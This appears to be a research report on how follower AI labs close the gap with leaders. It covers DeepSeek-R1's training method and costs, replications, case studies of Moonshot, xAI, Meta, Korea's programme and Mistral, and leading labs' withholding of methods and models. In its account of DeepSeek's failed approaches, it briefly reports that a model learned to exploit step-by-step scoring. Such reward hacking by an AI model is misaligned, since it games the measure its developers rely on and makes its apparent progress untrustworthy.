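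According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, outsiders guessed that OpenAI had trained o1 on human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek then showed that a model could learn to reason without them. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1.

*DeepSeek-R1* explains the method. DeepSeek took its existing base model, V3, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem and earned a reward for each correct one, plus a reward for laying out its reasoning in the right format. Training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

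advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the problems can't be too easy or too hard. The older method also needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict rewards. Comparing answers within a group makes that network unnecessary. DeepSeek's researchers had published this technique, called GRPO, before o1 came out.

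Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore built R1 by returning to the base model, training it on a few thousand readable examples, and then alternating reinforcement learning with imitation of good answers.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
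| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider (editing code) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 on mathematics and competitive programming but answered far fewer factual questions correctly. Leaked test questions probably explain little of the match in mathematics. R1 was trained before the 2025 AIME problems came out, and it still solved 75 percent of them, compared with 80 percent for o1.

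The main reinforcement learning runs for R1 took about 12 days on 512 chips. All of R1's post-training used 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour, not counting earlier experiments. Training the base model had taken 2.788 million chip-hours, 19 times as many, according to a DeepSeek paper quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026).

The base models also account for most of the estimated total compute, which is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. For o1, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that post-training added little. So if the tenfold difference is real, it mostly reflects how little compute DeepSeek needed to train a base model, and isn't evidence that DeepSeek copied o1's reasoning training with a tenth of the compute.

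The 130 days also don't measure how long a lab would need to start from nothing. DeepSeek already had the algorithm, and the training text for its base model ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, so this was partly parallel development. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models about two weeks after the announcement. That is hearsay, but DeepSeek's 12-day training runs make it plausible. Anthropic's first public reasoning model came out five months after o1, so turning a working method into a product may take much longer than discovering the method.

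R1 may not show what a lab can do with published information alone either. DeepSeek says its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it did not add them deliberately. Those answers could not have included o1's reasoning, given the data's July cut-off. But the American security agencies allege that DeepSeek also trained V3 and R1 on the outputs of American models, and outsiders cannot rule that out.

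### What R1 gave everyone else

DeepSeek disclosed much more than OpenAI had. Anyone could download R1's weights and read about the algorithm, the rewards and two approaches that had failed. The first was to score every step of the reasoning instead of the final answer, but DeepSeek found steps hard to define and check, and the model learned to exploit the scoring. The second was tree search, which had worked for board games but worked less well for text, which can continue in far more ways. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) uses R1 as an example of a project that recorded its failures.

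The revised paper adds that reinforcement learning failed on DeepSeek's early models with 7 and 16 billion weights and succeeded only on larger ones. A follower that knew this could avoid months of work on models that were too small. DeepSeek cautions, however, that its failures do not prove the abandoned approaches can never work.

DeepSeek did not initially release R1's training data or full settings, so other teams had to reconstruct them. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reviews these efforts. Most teams started from Alibaba's open Qwen weights and had R1 write worked solutions for training.

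Light-R1 avoided pre-training by starting from Alibaba's Qwen model with 32 billion weights, which had probably taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train. Its developers collected a million mathematics problems, had a small model attempt them, and kept those it usually failed. R1 then solved about 76,000 of these, and the developers discarded its wrong answers. After a first round of training, they selected about 3,000 of the hardest problems for a second. They also removed questions that appeared in the common tests. Light-R1 scored 73.0 percent on AIME 2024, slightly above the 72.6 percent scored by a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers.

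A larger project, AM, assembled 1.4 million examples covering more subjects and scored 76.5 percent with a 72-billion-weight Qwen model. This score is less certain because Zhang and colleagues found that only Light-R1 and one other project explicitly reported removing test questions from their training data.

Both teams still had to find suitable problems, check the answers, and train and test their models, and neither matched R1 itself.

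### Why it helps to know that something works

Once somebody has shown that an approach works, other labs can put serious resources into it with less fear of wasting them. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect. Suppose a lab has five equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and each takes two months to test. The lab will need six months on average if it tests them one after another, but only two months if a rival reveals which idea works.

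A rival's announcement is rarely specific. It may reveal only that some method works, so the follower still has to search for it, as DeepSeek did when it tried step-by-step scoring and tree search. But knowing that a method works gives the follower a good reason to continue after a failure. If DeepSeek had never heard of o1, it might reasonably have dropped the idea when its small models did not improve.

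Rethink Priorities concludes that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3, and mainly lacked the knowledge that larger language models would be so useful. It guesses that if OpenAI had not published, another lab would have needed about six months to make the same discovery, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Publishing every training setting saves a copier only about 8 percent of its computing costs. These rough estimates, all from one researcher, suggest that a strong lab gains more from learning the result than from learning the details, and a leader cannot easily hide the result while selling the model.

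### Knowledge that flows both ways

Leaders can adopt GRPO too, and they have far more compute. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a 10 percent rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3 percent. An effect of that size would hardly make up for having a tenth of the compute, though market value is a poor measure of AI capability. Companies also learn more from nearby companies, which favours the rich labs around San Francisco over a project based elsewhere.

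Researchers who change employers take with them practical knowledge that papers leave out, such as how to rescue a failing training run. The clearest case is Anthropic, whose founders included people who had made GPT-3 at OpenAI. Anthropic may have matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, well before Meta did, but this is only an outsider's guess.

Followers can gain staff this way, as Mistral did from OpenAI, but the leaders pay better. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

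DeepSeek seems to have kept its most important people anyway, at least for a time. The revised R1 paper marks the authors who have left, and none of the 18 core contributors is among them. A new public project would first have to recruit such people. The GPT-3 estimates suggest that even a few people with the right experience can save millions of dollars in computing.

### Are copies getting faster?

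| Original | Copy | What the copier had | Months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Gopher | Detailed paper | 7 | Better |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B | Detailed paper, later open tools | 23 | About 2 percent lower |
| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold | Conference presentation | 7 | About 10 points lower |
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Announcement and sample reasoning | 4.3 | Level on mathematics, behind on facts |
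| DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight R1 student | Light-R1 | Paper and open weights | Under 4 | Level on mathematics |

The first lab to match GPT-3 took seven months, and the first to publicly match o1 took about four. This is weak evidence that catching up is getting faster, because copying o1 required only new post-training on an existing base model, while copying GPT-3 required a very large pre-training run.

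The wait for a comparable model with released weights has fallen much more. It was 23 months for GPT-3, 14 to 16 months for GPT-4 (depending on how close the match has to be), and about four months for o1. But part of that fall comes from companies' decisions about what to release. If DeepMind had published Gopher's weights as soon as it built the model, the figure for GPT-3 would have been seven months.

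Failed attempts also rarely become public. EleutherAI's did because the group worked in the open, but a company that gives up has little reason to announce it. Suppose ten labs try to copy a system, three succeed after four, six and eight months, and seven give up. The published cases would show an average of six months, but a lab making the attempt would have had only a 30 percent chance of succeeding within eight.

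Secret successes bias the record in the opposite direction. Gopher stayed secret for a year, and if the story about Anthropic is true, the fastest known copy of o1 never appeared in a paper. The published times may therefore be too long for an established lab with plenty of compute, but they are more likely to be too short for a new project, because inexperienced teams are the most likely to have failed without anyone hearing about it.

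## Lagging organisations that tried to catch up

Of five followers with very different resources, Moonshot kept the steadiest short lag, though it had neither the most chips nor the most money. For a year, its models were about four to seven months behind on the ECI when released, and it had a small fraction of the leaders' compute. xAI and Meta each spent heavily and roughly matched the public frontier, then fell back. South Korea's public programme and Mistral have mostly been further behind.

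### Moonshot

Moonshot, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a model with a trillion weights that uses 32 billion of them for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a twentieth of Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5, which came out a month later. InfoQ (2025) reports that Moonshot trained the model on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with American export rules.

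Moonshot had so little compute that it could not risk a failed run. "We knew we didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute," its president, Yutong Zhang, said in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026). Moonshot wanted to use Muon, a published optimiser (the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its weights), because models trained with it learn more from each token. But in large models, Muon can let some of the network's internal scores grow until training breaks down. Moonshot added a step that scales the weights back whenever those scores pass 100. It had first trained a smaller model, with 9 billion active weights, using standard Muon, and then tested whether the added step made models learn less well. It found no harm and used the step for K2, which finished pre-training without any spikes in its error.

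Moonshot's funding followed its results. Its founder told staff in late 2025 that the company had over 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in cash, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* (2026). Its two latest rounds had brought in more than $1.2 billion. It sought another $2 billion in May 2026, and in July it raised over $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, as Lv reports in *Moonshot AI’s Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion* (2026). Investors had valued it at about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025.

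Kimi K3, released that July, had 2.8 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as K2. Moonshot AI says better designs, data and training recipes made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 in turning compute into capability. If so, Moonshot's own improvements over one year were close to the 3× estimate for pre-training and well short of the 10× central estimate for catching up. The rest of its progress had to come from more compute, post-training and any lessons from stronger models.

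Moonshot AI began post-training with a round of imitation, then used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialist models for different subjects and levels of effort, and merged them into one by on-policy distillation. Because the teacher models were its own, Moonshot had all the token probabilities that a paid service would have withheld. The practice tasks for agents ran in 51 million sandboxes, small isolated computers in which the model could run programs safely, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

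Moonshot's K3 uses a version of MLA, a memory-saving design that DeepSeek, another follower, invented and published. The American government alleges that Moonshot also trained on the outputs of Claude, a leading model.

It is unclear how much compute Moonshot has, partly because it may have obtained some of it illegally. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in July that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used more of them in Thailand. Stan (2026) notes in *White House* that Nvidia's boss disagrees. In November, Bloomberg found financing documents for Moonshot's rental of 32 servers in western China for $65 million, about 350 percent above the American rate. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026).

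At the usual eight chips per server, that deal would cover only 256 chips, far too few to explain K3. If the documents are genuine, the price, four and a half times the normal rate, shows that the buyer was very short of chips. A follower that could buy chips legally would get many more for the same budget. Moonshot has also reportedly tried to rent chips held in Europe, which American law does not currently prevent (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

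K3's scores are disputed, but Moonshot conceded that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and was noticeably less pleasant to use. Three months later, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. According to Maier, it kept K3's base and received substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Maier adds that Moonshot had reworked its software so that extra compute would bring steady gains. Reusing the base let Moonshot ship a better model without waiting for another pre-training run. It had also developed K2's base further for its next three main releases.

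Success has made Moonshot's position harder in some ways. Rivals are trying to hire its best staff, and it planned to offer them much more stock to stay, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot to raise $2 billion at $20 billion valuation* (2026). Demand for K3 was so high that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to save compute for existing customers, according to LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026), which also reports a confidential application to list in Hong Kong. Although Moonshot lagged only slightly in 2025, it still needs more resources for its next model. K4 will be significantly larger than K3 and will need more of the restricted chips, as Chen reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (2026).

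### What Chinese labs spend on compute

Moonshot does not publish its accounts, but two similar companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, do. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined, so at least one of them spent less than a twentieth of Anthropic's total. OpenAI spent even more than Anthropic.

The comparison may overstate the difference a little. In related estimates, Epoch AI used spending figures that end in September 2025 for MiniMax and June 2025 for Zhipu, because neither had published accounts for the whole year. Both companies were growing, so their spending in calendar 2025 was probably higher. Computing prices also vary by place, although those in the Moonshot documents suggest that a Chinese lab gets less computing for its money when it needs Nvidia's best chips.

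At a catch-up rate of 10×, the lag formula predicts that a lab with a twentieth of the leader's training compute would be about nine months behind. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was only three to seven months behind, depending on the test.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, was more pessimistic than these results suggest. Epoch AI quoted him in April 2026 as saying that "the truth may be that the gap" between American and Chinese AI "is actually widening". His view deserves weight because he knows what his company can afford, and chief executives don't usually benefit from saying their products are falling behind. But Zhipu then released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and neither fits a rapidly growing lag in public models, though Tang could still be right about unreleased ones.

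Nathan Lambert had also expected the lag to grow as training became more expensive, but by July 2026 he had begun to doubt this. In their podcast, Lambert and Brand suggest that Chinese labs get so much from their budgets partly because salaries are lower and because they have had relatively few users to serve, which frees chips for research. On a visit, Brand also got the impression that the teams were two or three hundred people, mostly in their mid-twenties, who wanted to make one model very good and had no side projects. An engineer at Moonshot told Lambert that it also helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier.

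Lambert and Brand think the labs' access to chips has also grown a lot, through smuggling, rented foreign data centres and Chinese-made chips. If they are right, the 2025 spending ratio is a poor guide to 2026. Some of what looks like unusual efficiency would also be compute that outsiders have not counted, though nobody has worked out how much.

### xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI tried the opposite approach. It started in 2023, years after OpenAI, and bought compute faster than expected. xAI says it built its first large cluster, 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024. Its later data centre, Colossus 2, became the largest in the world.

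In February 2025, less than two years after xAI began, its Grok 3 model was roughly level with the public frontier. But Anthropic and OpenAI soon matched Grok 3 and Grok 4 with much less compute; GPT-5 used about a fifth as much. In the lag formula, xAI had a compute ratio above 1 and a *k* of perhaps 5, so its extra chips mostly made up for less efficient methods.

xAI did not keep its place. In November 2026, Musk said that Grok 4.8, which was about to come out, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to the International Business Times UK. Opus 5.5 was not Anthropic's strongest public model at the time, so the admission implies a larger gap to the frontier than it seems to. Musk also predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. That would be a fast recovery, but it would only bring xAI past a model that the leader had already improved on.

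By June 2026, xAI was renting compute to Anthropic. In *The Moonshot*, an essay on how a group of countries could build a frontier lab, Leicht (2026) takes this as a sign that companies close to the frontier see no business case for being second best. xAI may have had a more ordinary reason, such as spare capacity between training runs. Either way, the rental suggests that xAI's main shortage was not chips.

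Renting compute to a leader also widens the gap in two ways, because the follower has less compute and the leader has more. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 50. If the follower rents 20 units to the leader, it has 30 against 120, and its ratio falls from a half to a quarter. At a catch-up rate of 10×, that adds about two months to its lag. A public project that built a large cluster and then struggled to use it would also be tempted to rent out the chips to recover some of the money.

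Staff turnover may have been a bigger problem for xAI. Six of its twelve founders had left by February 2026, when it became part of SpaceX. A lab whose senior researchers keep leaving loses practical knowledge that is not in published papers, though the departures do not prove that xAI's research suffered.

### Meta

Meta had more money than any other company here and, for a time, almost no lag. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1-405B was one month behind the best closed models. Meta achieved this with a conventional design and a great deal of compute. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites Stanford AI Index estimates that the model's training compute cost about $170 million, compared with $79 million for GPT-4.

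That approach soon looked inefficient. Meta's published figures imply that training Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, Moonshot's K2 scored 11 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with about a thirteenth of the training compute.

Llama 4 Maverick came out in April 2025 and was almost seven months behind. In the meantime, OpenAI had introduced reasoning models and DeepSeek had published a method for making them, but Maverick was not one. Its training run was also not large. It used 17 billion weights per token and about 22 trillion training tokens, or some 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a seventeenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1-405B. Meta had put its large budget into the much bigger Llama 4 Behemoth, which was partly meant to teach the smaller models. Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta then discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a closed model.

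Meta's lag grew by almost six months between two model generations, even as its resources grew. It had the chips to adopt the new method but did not do so in time. Any follower that plans one large training run long in advance faces this risk, because the run will use the methods that were current when it was planned.

Meta responded by buying talent. In June 2025 it invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and recruited its founder to run a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It also hired researchers from its rivals with very large pay packages. Meta released the group's first model, Muse Spark, in 2026 but kept its weights private. Leicht still counted Meta among the firms close to the frontier that June, but described the new lab as beset by internal drama.

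Muse Spark shows that a rich company can rebuild a failing effort in about a year. It also ended Meta's role as the main Western supplier of near-frontier weights, at least for now. A project that had planned to build on Llama would have had to find another base model partway through.

### South Korea's foundation model programme

Of these cases, the Korean programme is the closest to a government-backed fast follower. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage, and gave them support such as computing power and data. It wanted them to reach about 95 percent of the performance of leading global models, and planned to raise the target as foreign models improved. It also planned to test the teams every six months and drop the weakest until two were left.

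Teams could use published designs and open-source code, but each had to start with untrained weights and do its own pre-training. In January 2026, the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, because its model's image-processing component used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. It also eliminated NC AI because of its scores. The ministry had planned to drop only one team at that stage, so it held another competition and added a startup, Motif Technologies.

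The rule has a real drawback, since a team that started from a good Chinese base model could have used nearly all its compute for post-training. But it forces the teams to learn pre-training, which they would need if the supply of open weights stopped. It also makes sense for a country that wants to avoid depending on foreign companies. A rule limited to the main language network would probably have preserved most of these benefits and kept Naver in the programme.

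The models from the three original survivors are modest in size. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) identifies LG's model as K-EXAONE-236B-A23B, which means it has 236 billion weights and uses 23 billion at a time. In tests of Korean-language ability, *KLEAR* (2026) ran K-EXAONE on four chips, SK Telecom's A.X K1 on eight and Upstage's Solar Open on two. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3.

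Size alone doesn't explain K-EXAONE's lag. If LG trained it on as much text as Moonshot used for K2, training took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 70 percent of K2's total. LG released it around the end of 2025, nearly six months after K2, and reported that it slightly beat the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on 13 tests. On the ECI, that version of Qwen3 matched OpenAI's o3, a closed model from April 2025. K-EXAONE was therefore roughly eight and a half months behind closed models, and probably further behind on unpublished tests, because LG chose the 13 it reported.

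This is a respectable start for a team that had been in the programme for about five months, but it also shows how far the target was from a short lag. The larger project planned for 2027 would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Even if each did the work of ten H100s, together they would provide about 6 percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had been quadrupling its total each year. Lee reports that the new plan has also made the original programme's future uncertain, so the teams may have to change their plans before completing the first one.

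### Mistral

Mistral's record is harder to explain by a shortage of money. The French company raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. That was more than Moonshot's cash reserve a few months later. Yet Mistral had gone from about five months behind the frontier in July 2024 to about eight in May 2025. Leicht wrote in June 2026 that neither Mistral nor its Canadian counterpart Cohere had come close to the frontier.

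Most of the funding came after those two measurements, so it could not have shortened the lags they recorded. Mistral also sells tailored systems to European businesses and governments, and it may not need the strongest possible model for that work. Its case is weak evidence about what a European team could do if it concentrated on closing the lag, but it shows that experienced founders, open releases and more than a billion euros are not enough by themselves to close it.

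### What went with a short lag

| Follower | Compute and money | Main borrowed inputs | Continuity | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Small at first, then growing fast | Published methods, allegedly Claude's outputs | Shared bases, a new model about every three months | 6.8 months, falling to 5.0 by April 2026 |
| xAI | Among the largest anywhere | Published methods | Half the founders gone in under three years | Near zero in early 2025, clearly behind by late 2026 |
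| Meta | Very large | Published methods, later rivals' staff | New lab, leaders and release policy after Llama 4 | 1 month, then almost 7 |
| Korean programme | Small, mostly public support | Designs and code, but no foreign weights | Teams dropped and added, second plan begun | About 8.5 months on LG's chosen tests |
| Mistral | Moderate | Published methods, some staff from larger labs | Same founders | About 5 months, then 8 |

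Having more compute did not reliably give these followers a shorter lag. xAI and Meta had far more than Moonshot, but neither kept its lag short. Compute clearly matters within a single follower's history, though. Moonshot's lag shortened as its training runs grew, and K3.1 Pro improved because Moonshot put more compute into reinforcement learning. Most likely, a follower needs enough compute to train at the necessary scale, and beyond that, the quality of its methods determines how much extra compute helps.

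Borrowing helps, but it does not explain the differences between these organisations very well, because they all read the same papers. Moonshot allegedly took more from closed models than the others did. The earlier estimate for distillation suggests that without those outputs it would have been two to five months further behind, which would put its lag close to Mistral's or K-EXAONE's. A law-abiding project may therefore be unable to match Moonshot's record.

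Moonshot and Meta differed most clearly in continuity. Moonshot improved the same line of models in small steps, so it could add a new method within about three months. Meta made large changes between generations and was unprepared when the method changed. But results also affected continuity. Meta reorganised because Llama 4 had disappointed, and Moonshot's investors and staff had good reasons to stay. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors that influence one another.

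These followers also needed a specific kind of talent. Mistral and Meta had plenty of distinguished researchers, but Moonshot's advantage, if Brand's impression is right, was having a few hundred people working on one thing. A government can fund a team like that, but it will be harder to build if the programme splits its money among five competing teams or several countries' national champions.

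### The followers who dropped out

Every company in the table is still releasing models, so the table leaves out the followers that gave up. The press gave the name "AI tigers" to six startups that Chinese investors favoured in 2024: Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. They are a fairer sample, because the press picked them out before anyone knew how they would do. By early 2025, 01.AI had stopped pre-training very large models and was building products on other companies' models, and Baichuan had turned to medicine. StepFun still aims to catch up within six months but has not set any of the open-weight records on the ECI.

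That leaves three of the six, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, among the best-known followers in 2026. The six were already a select group, since each had raised large sums from investors. DeepSeek, which did as well as any of them, was not one of the six. A government choosing a national team in 2024 could easily have picked one of the companies that dropped out and missed DeepSeek, which went on to release R1.

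## What leading labs withhold and how that affects followers

Leading labs now publish little about how they train their models, and in 2026 they began withholding some models from ordinary customers. Followers have not fallen further behind the public frontier since then. But their lag is usually measured from the date a leader releases a model, which leaves out any time the lab had already been using it internally.

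### Training methods

OpenAI published GPT-3's design and training settings in 2020, but described o1's training only in general terms in 2024. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is about 245 pages, but it describes the training data and process in roughly a page, much of it about how Anthropic's web crawler treats website owners. Anthropic says it trained the model on public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, then did substantial post-training. The card leaves out the number of weights, the amount of text, the training compute and the reinforcement learning method.

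A system card is mainly a safety document, so it cannot fairly be compared with a research paper. But Anthropic does not appear to have published a research paper on how it trained the model either.

Outsiders also find it harder to estimate how much compute the leaders used to train their models. Epoch AI calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and its May 2026 table has no figure for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The table does have figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Some figures may be missing because Epoch hasn't finished its estimates, since Kimi K2.6 has no figure either.

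*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) observes that frontier labs rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents. An inventor has to publish an invention to patent it, and can then stop others from using it. Trade secrets stay unpublished, but a follower can generally use any that it works out independently.

Labs can also publish late, as DeepMind did when it built Gopher in 2020 and kept it secret for a year. For a follower that wants to stay six months behind, a one-year delay is almost as bad as permanent secrecy, because the follower needs the method before the paper comes out.

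Staff who change employers have always taken some of these secrets with them. Leicht calls hiring from the leading labs a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage, and warns that it may soon stop working because the labs increasingly separate their teams. If a training method has five parts and each team knows only one, a follower has to hire someone from all five teams, rather than one person who knows the whole method, and the five may never have seen the parts work together. Leicht gives no evidence of how far this separation has gone, and a lab that takes it too far will slow down its own research.

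### Models that outsiders cannot use

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. In tests, the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Epoch AI later put it about seven months ahead of the trend on cybersecurity tests. Restricting the model this way was unusual for a company that makes its money by selling access. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since GPT-2, in 2019, that a developer initially kept from the public entirely, though this overlooks Gopher.

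Anthropic (2026) describes its next releases, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and has safeguards that block some subjects, while Mythos 5 was for a few trusted partners. A release like this barely hinders followers outside the blocked subjects, because they can still buy the model's answers on mathematics or ordinary programming.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both models, which did not return until 1 July. Leicht says the government was concerned about domestic cybersecurity and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. According to Lawfare, OpenAI also limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

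Neither episode lasted long enough to set followers back much. A project that used Fable 5 to write code or training examples lost it for 19 days and could have switched to another company's model. The withdrawal matters more as a precedent, because a government can cut off several labs' models at once, and a multinational follower would have no vote in the decision.

In August, Anthropic disclosed a stronger model that it did not intend to sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used the model heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Its lead over public models may have been small. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory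 models it never intends to release.

By November the gap between unreleased and public models seems to have grown. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

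Those two proposals would have opposite effects on followers. If the leaders stopped training, followers would gradually catch up. If the leaders kept training but stopped releasing, the frontier would keep moving and followers would have much less to learn from.

Mills relies on anonymous sources and describes a debate rather than a decision, but the companies' replies support part of the story. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Some results from the unreleased models are also public. A mathematician at Anthropic used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematics problems.

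### How long labs hold their models

Companies only occasionally reveal when they began using a model, so few cases are documented. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) collects three cases, for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's dates for o3 and the history of Gopher add two more.

| Model | Count starts with | Count ends with | Time |
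|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Completion, December 2020 | Publication | 12 months |
| GPT-4 | Internal use and testing, 2022 | Public release | About 6 months |
| o3 | Announcement, December 2024 | Public release | 3.9 months |
| GPT-5 | Outside safety testing, 2025 | Public release | 3 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Internal use, February 2026 | Release to selected partners | 6 weeks |

The rows start at different points, and most of the times are minimums. OpenAI must have had a working o3 before announcing it, and probably used GPT-5 internally before letting outsiders test it. The six weeks for Mythos Preview end with a release that most customers could not use. Fable 5, which was probably about as strong outside the blocked subjects, went on general sale by 12 June, up to three and a half months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview.

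Delaney and colleagues took the GPT-4 and GPT-5 figures as a sign that holding times had shortened, but Mythos Preview and Model 2 suggest the opposite. With so few cases, the safest conclusion is that leading labs usually hold a model for a few weeks to a few months before releasing it, and that they now never release some models.

Some researchers expect labs to withhold models for longer. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. One participant predicted that a lab would keep its large base model private, partly to prevent distillation, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. The lab would then earn money from the large model while followers could learn only from weaker copies.

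### What internal use adds to the lag

Suppose a leader's staff start using a model on 1 January and the leader puts it on sale on 1 June. A follower releases an equally good model on 1 October. The follower is four months behind the public frontier, but the leader had the capability for five months before selling it, so the true lag is nine months.

The follower may also have had its model for a while before releasing it. The full calculation is therefore

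true lag = measured lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time.

If the follower finished its model a month before release, its true lag was eight months. Followers usually have less reason to delay a release, because their models are not the most dangerous and they need the attention.

Adding the holding times above to a measured lag of six months gives a lag of about seven and a half months for a six-week hold, or nine and a half for a hold of three and a half months. For example, in August 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's score on a test of building browser attacks. This was about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but between five and six months after Anthropic's staff began using it.

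Measured lag is more misleading when holding times change. Suppose a follower is always nine months behind the internal frontier and releases its models at once. If the leaders hold their models for one month, its measured lag is eight months. If they gradually extend the hold to five months, its measured lag falls to four. The follower would seem to be catching up quickly even though its true lag was still nine months.

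A steady or shrinking lag on public indexes is weak evidence that secrecy does not hurt followers. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the lag for open-weight models may be too low because leading labs do not always release their most capable models.

### Open model lines that have closed

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but in April 2026, Meta offered Muse Spark only through its own service. According to Epoch AI, Meta has said it plans to "eventually" offer open versions of its new generation of models.

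Meta's decision to withhold Muse Spark's weights made a large difference to what other developers could download. Muse Spark scores 155.1 on the ECI, a score closed models had first reached only 62 days earlier. The best open-weight model available when it came out was eight months behind. Releasing the weights would have cut that lag to two months. Twelve days later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 cut it only to five months.

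Alibaba has moved in the same direction more gradually. It still publishes the weights of many Qwen models, but it kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025 and Qwen 3.6 Plus the following spring. In November 2026 it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported. Outsiders lost very little from the earlier closures, since Qwen3-Max scored slightly below an open Qwen model from two months before, and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored less than a point above Kimi K2.5, which anyone could download.

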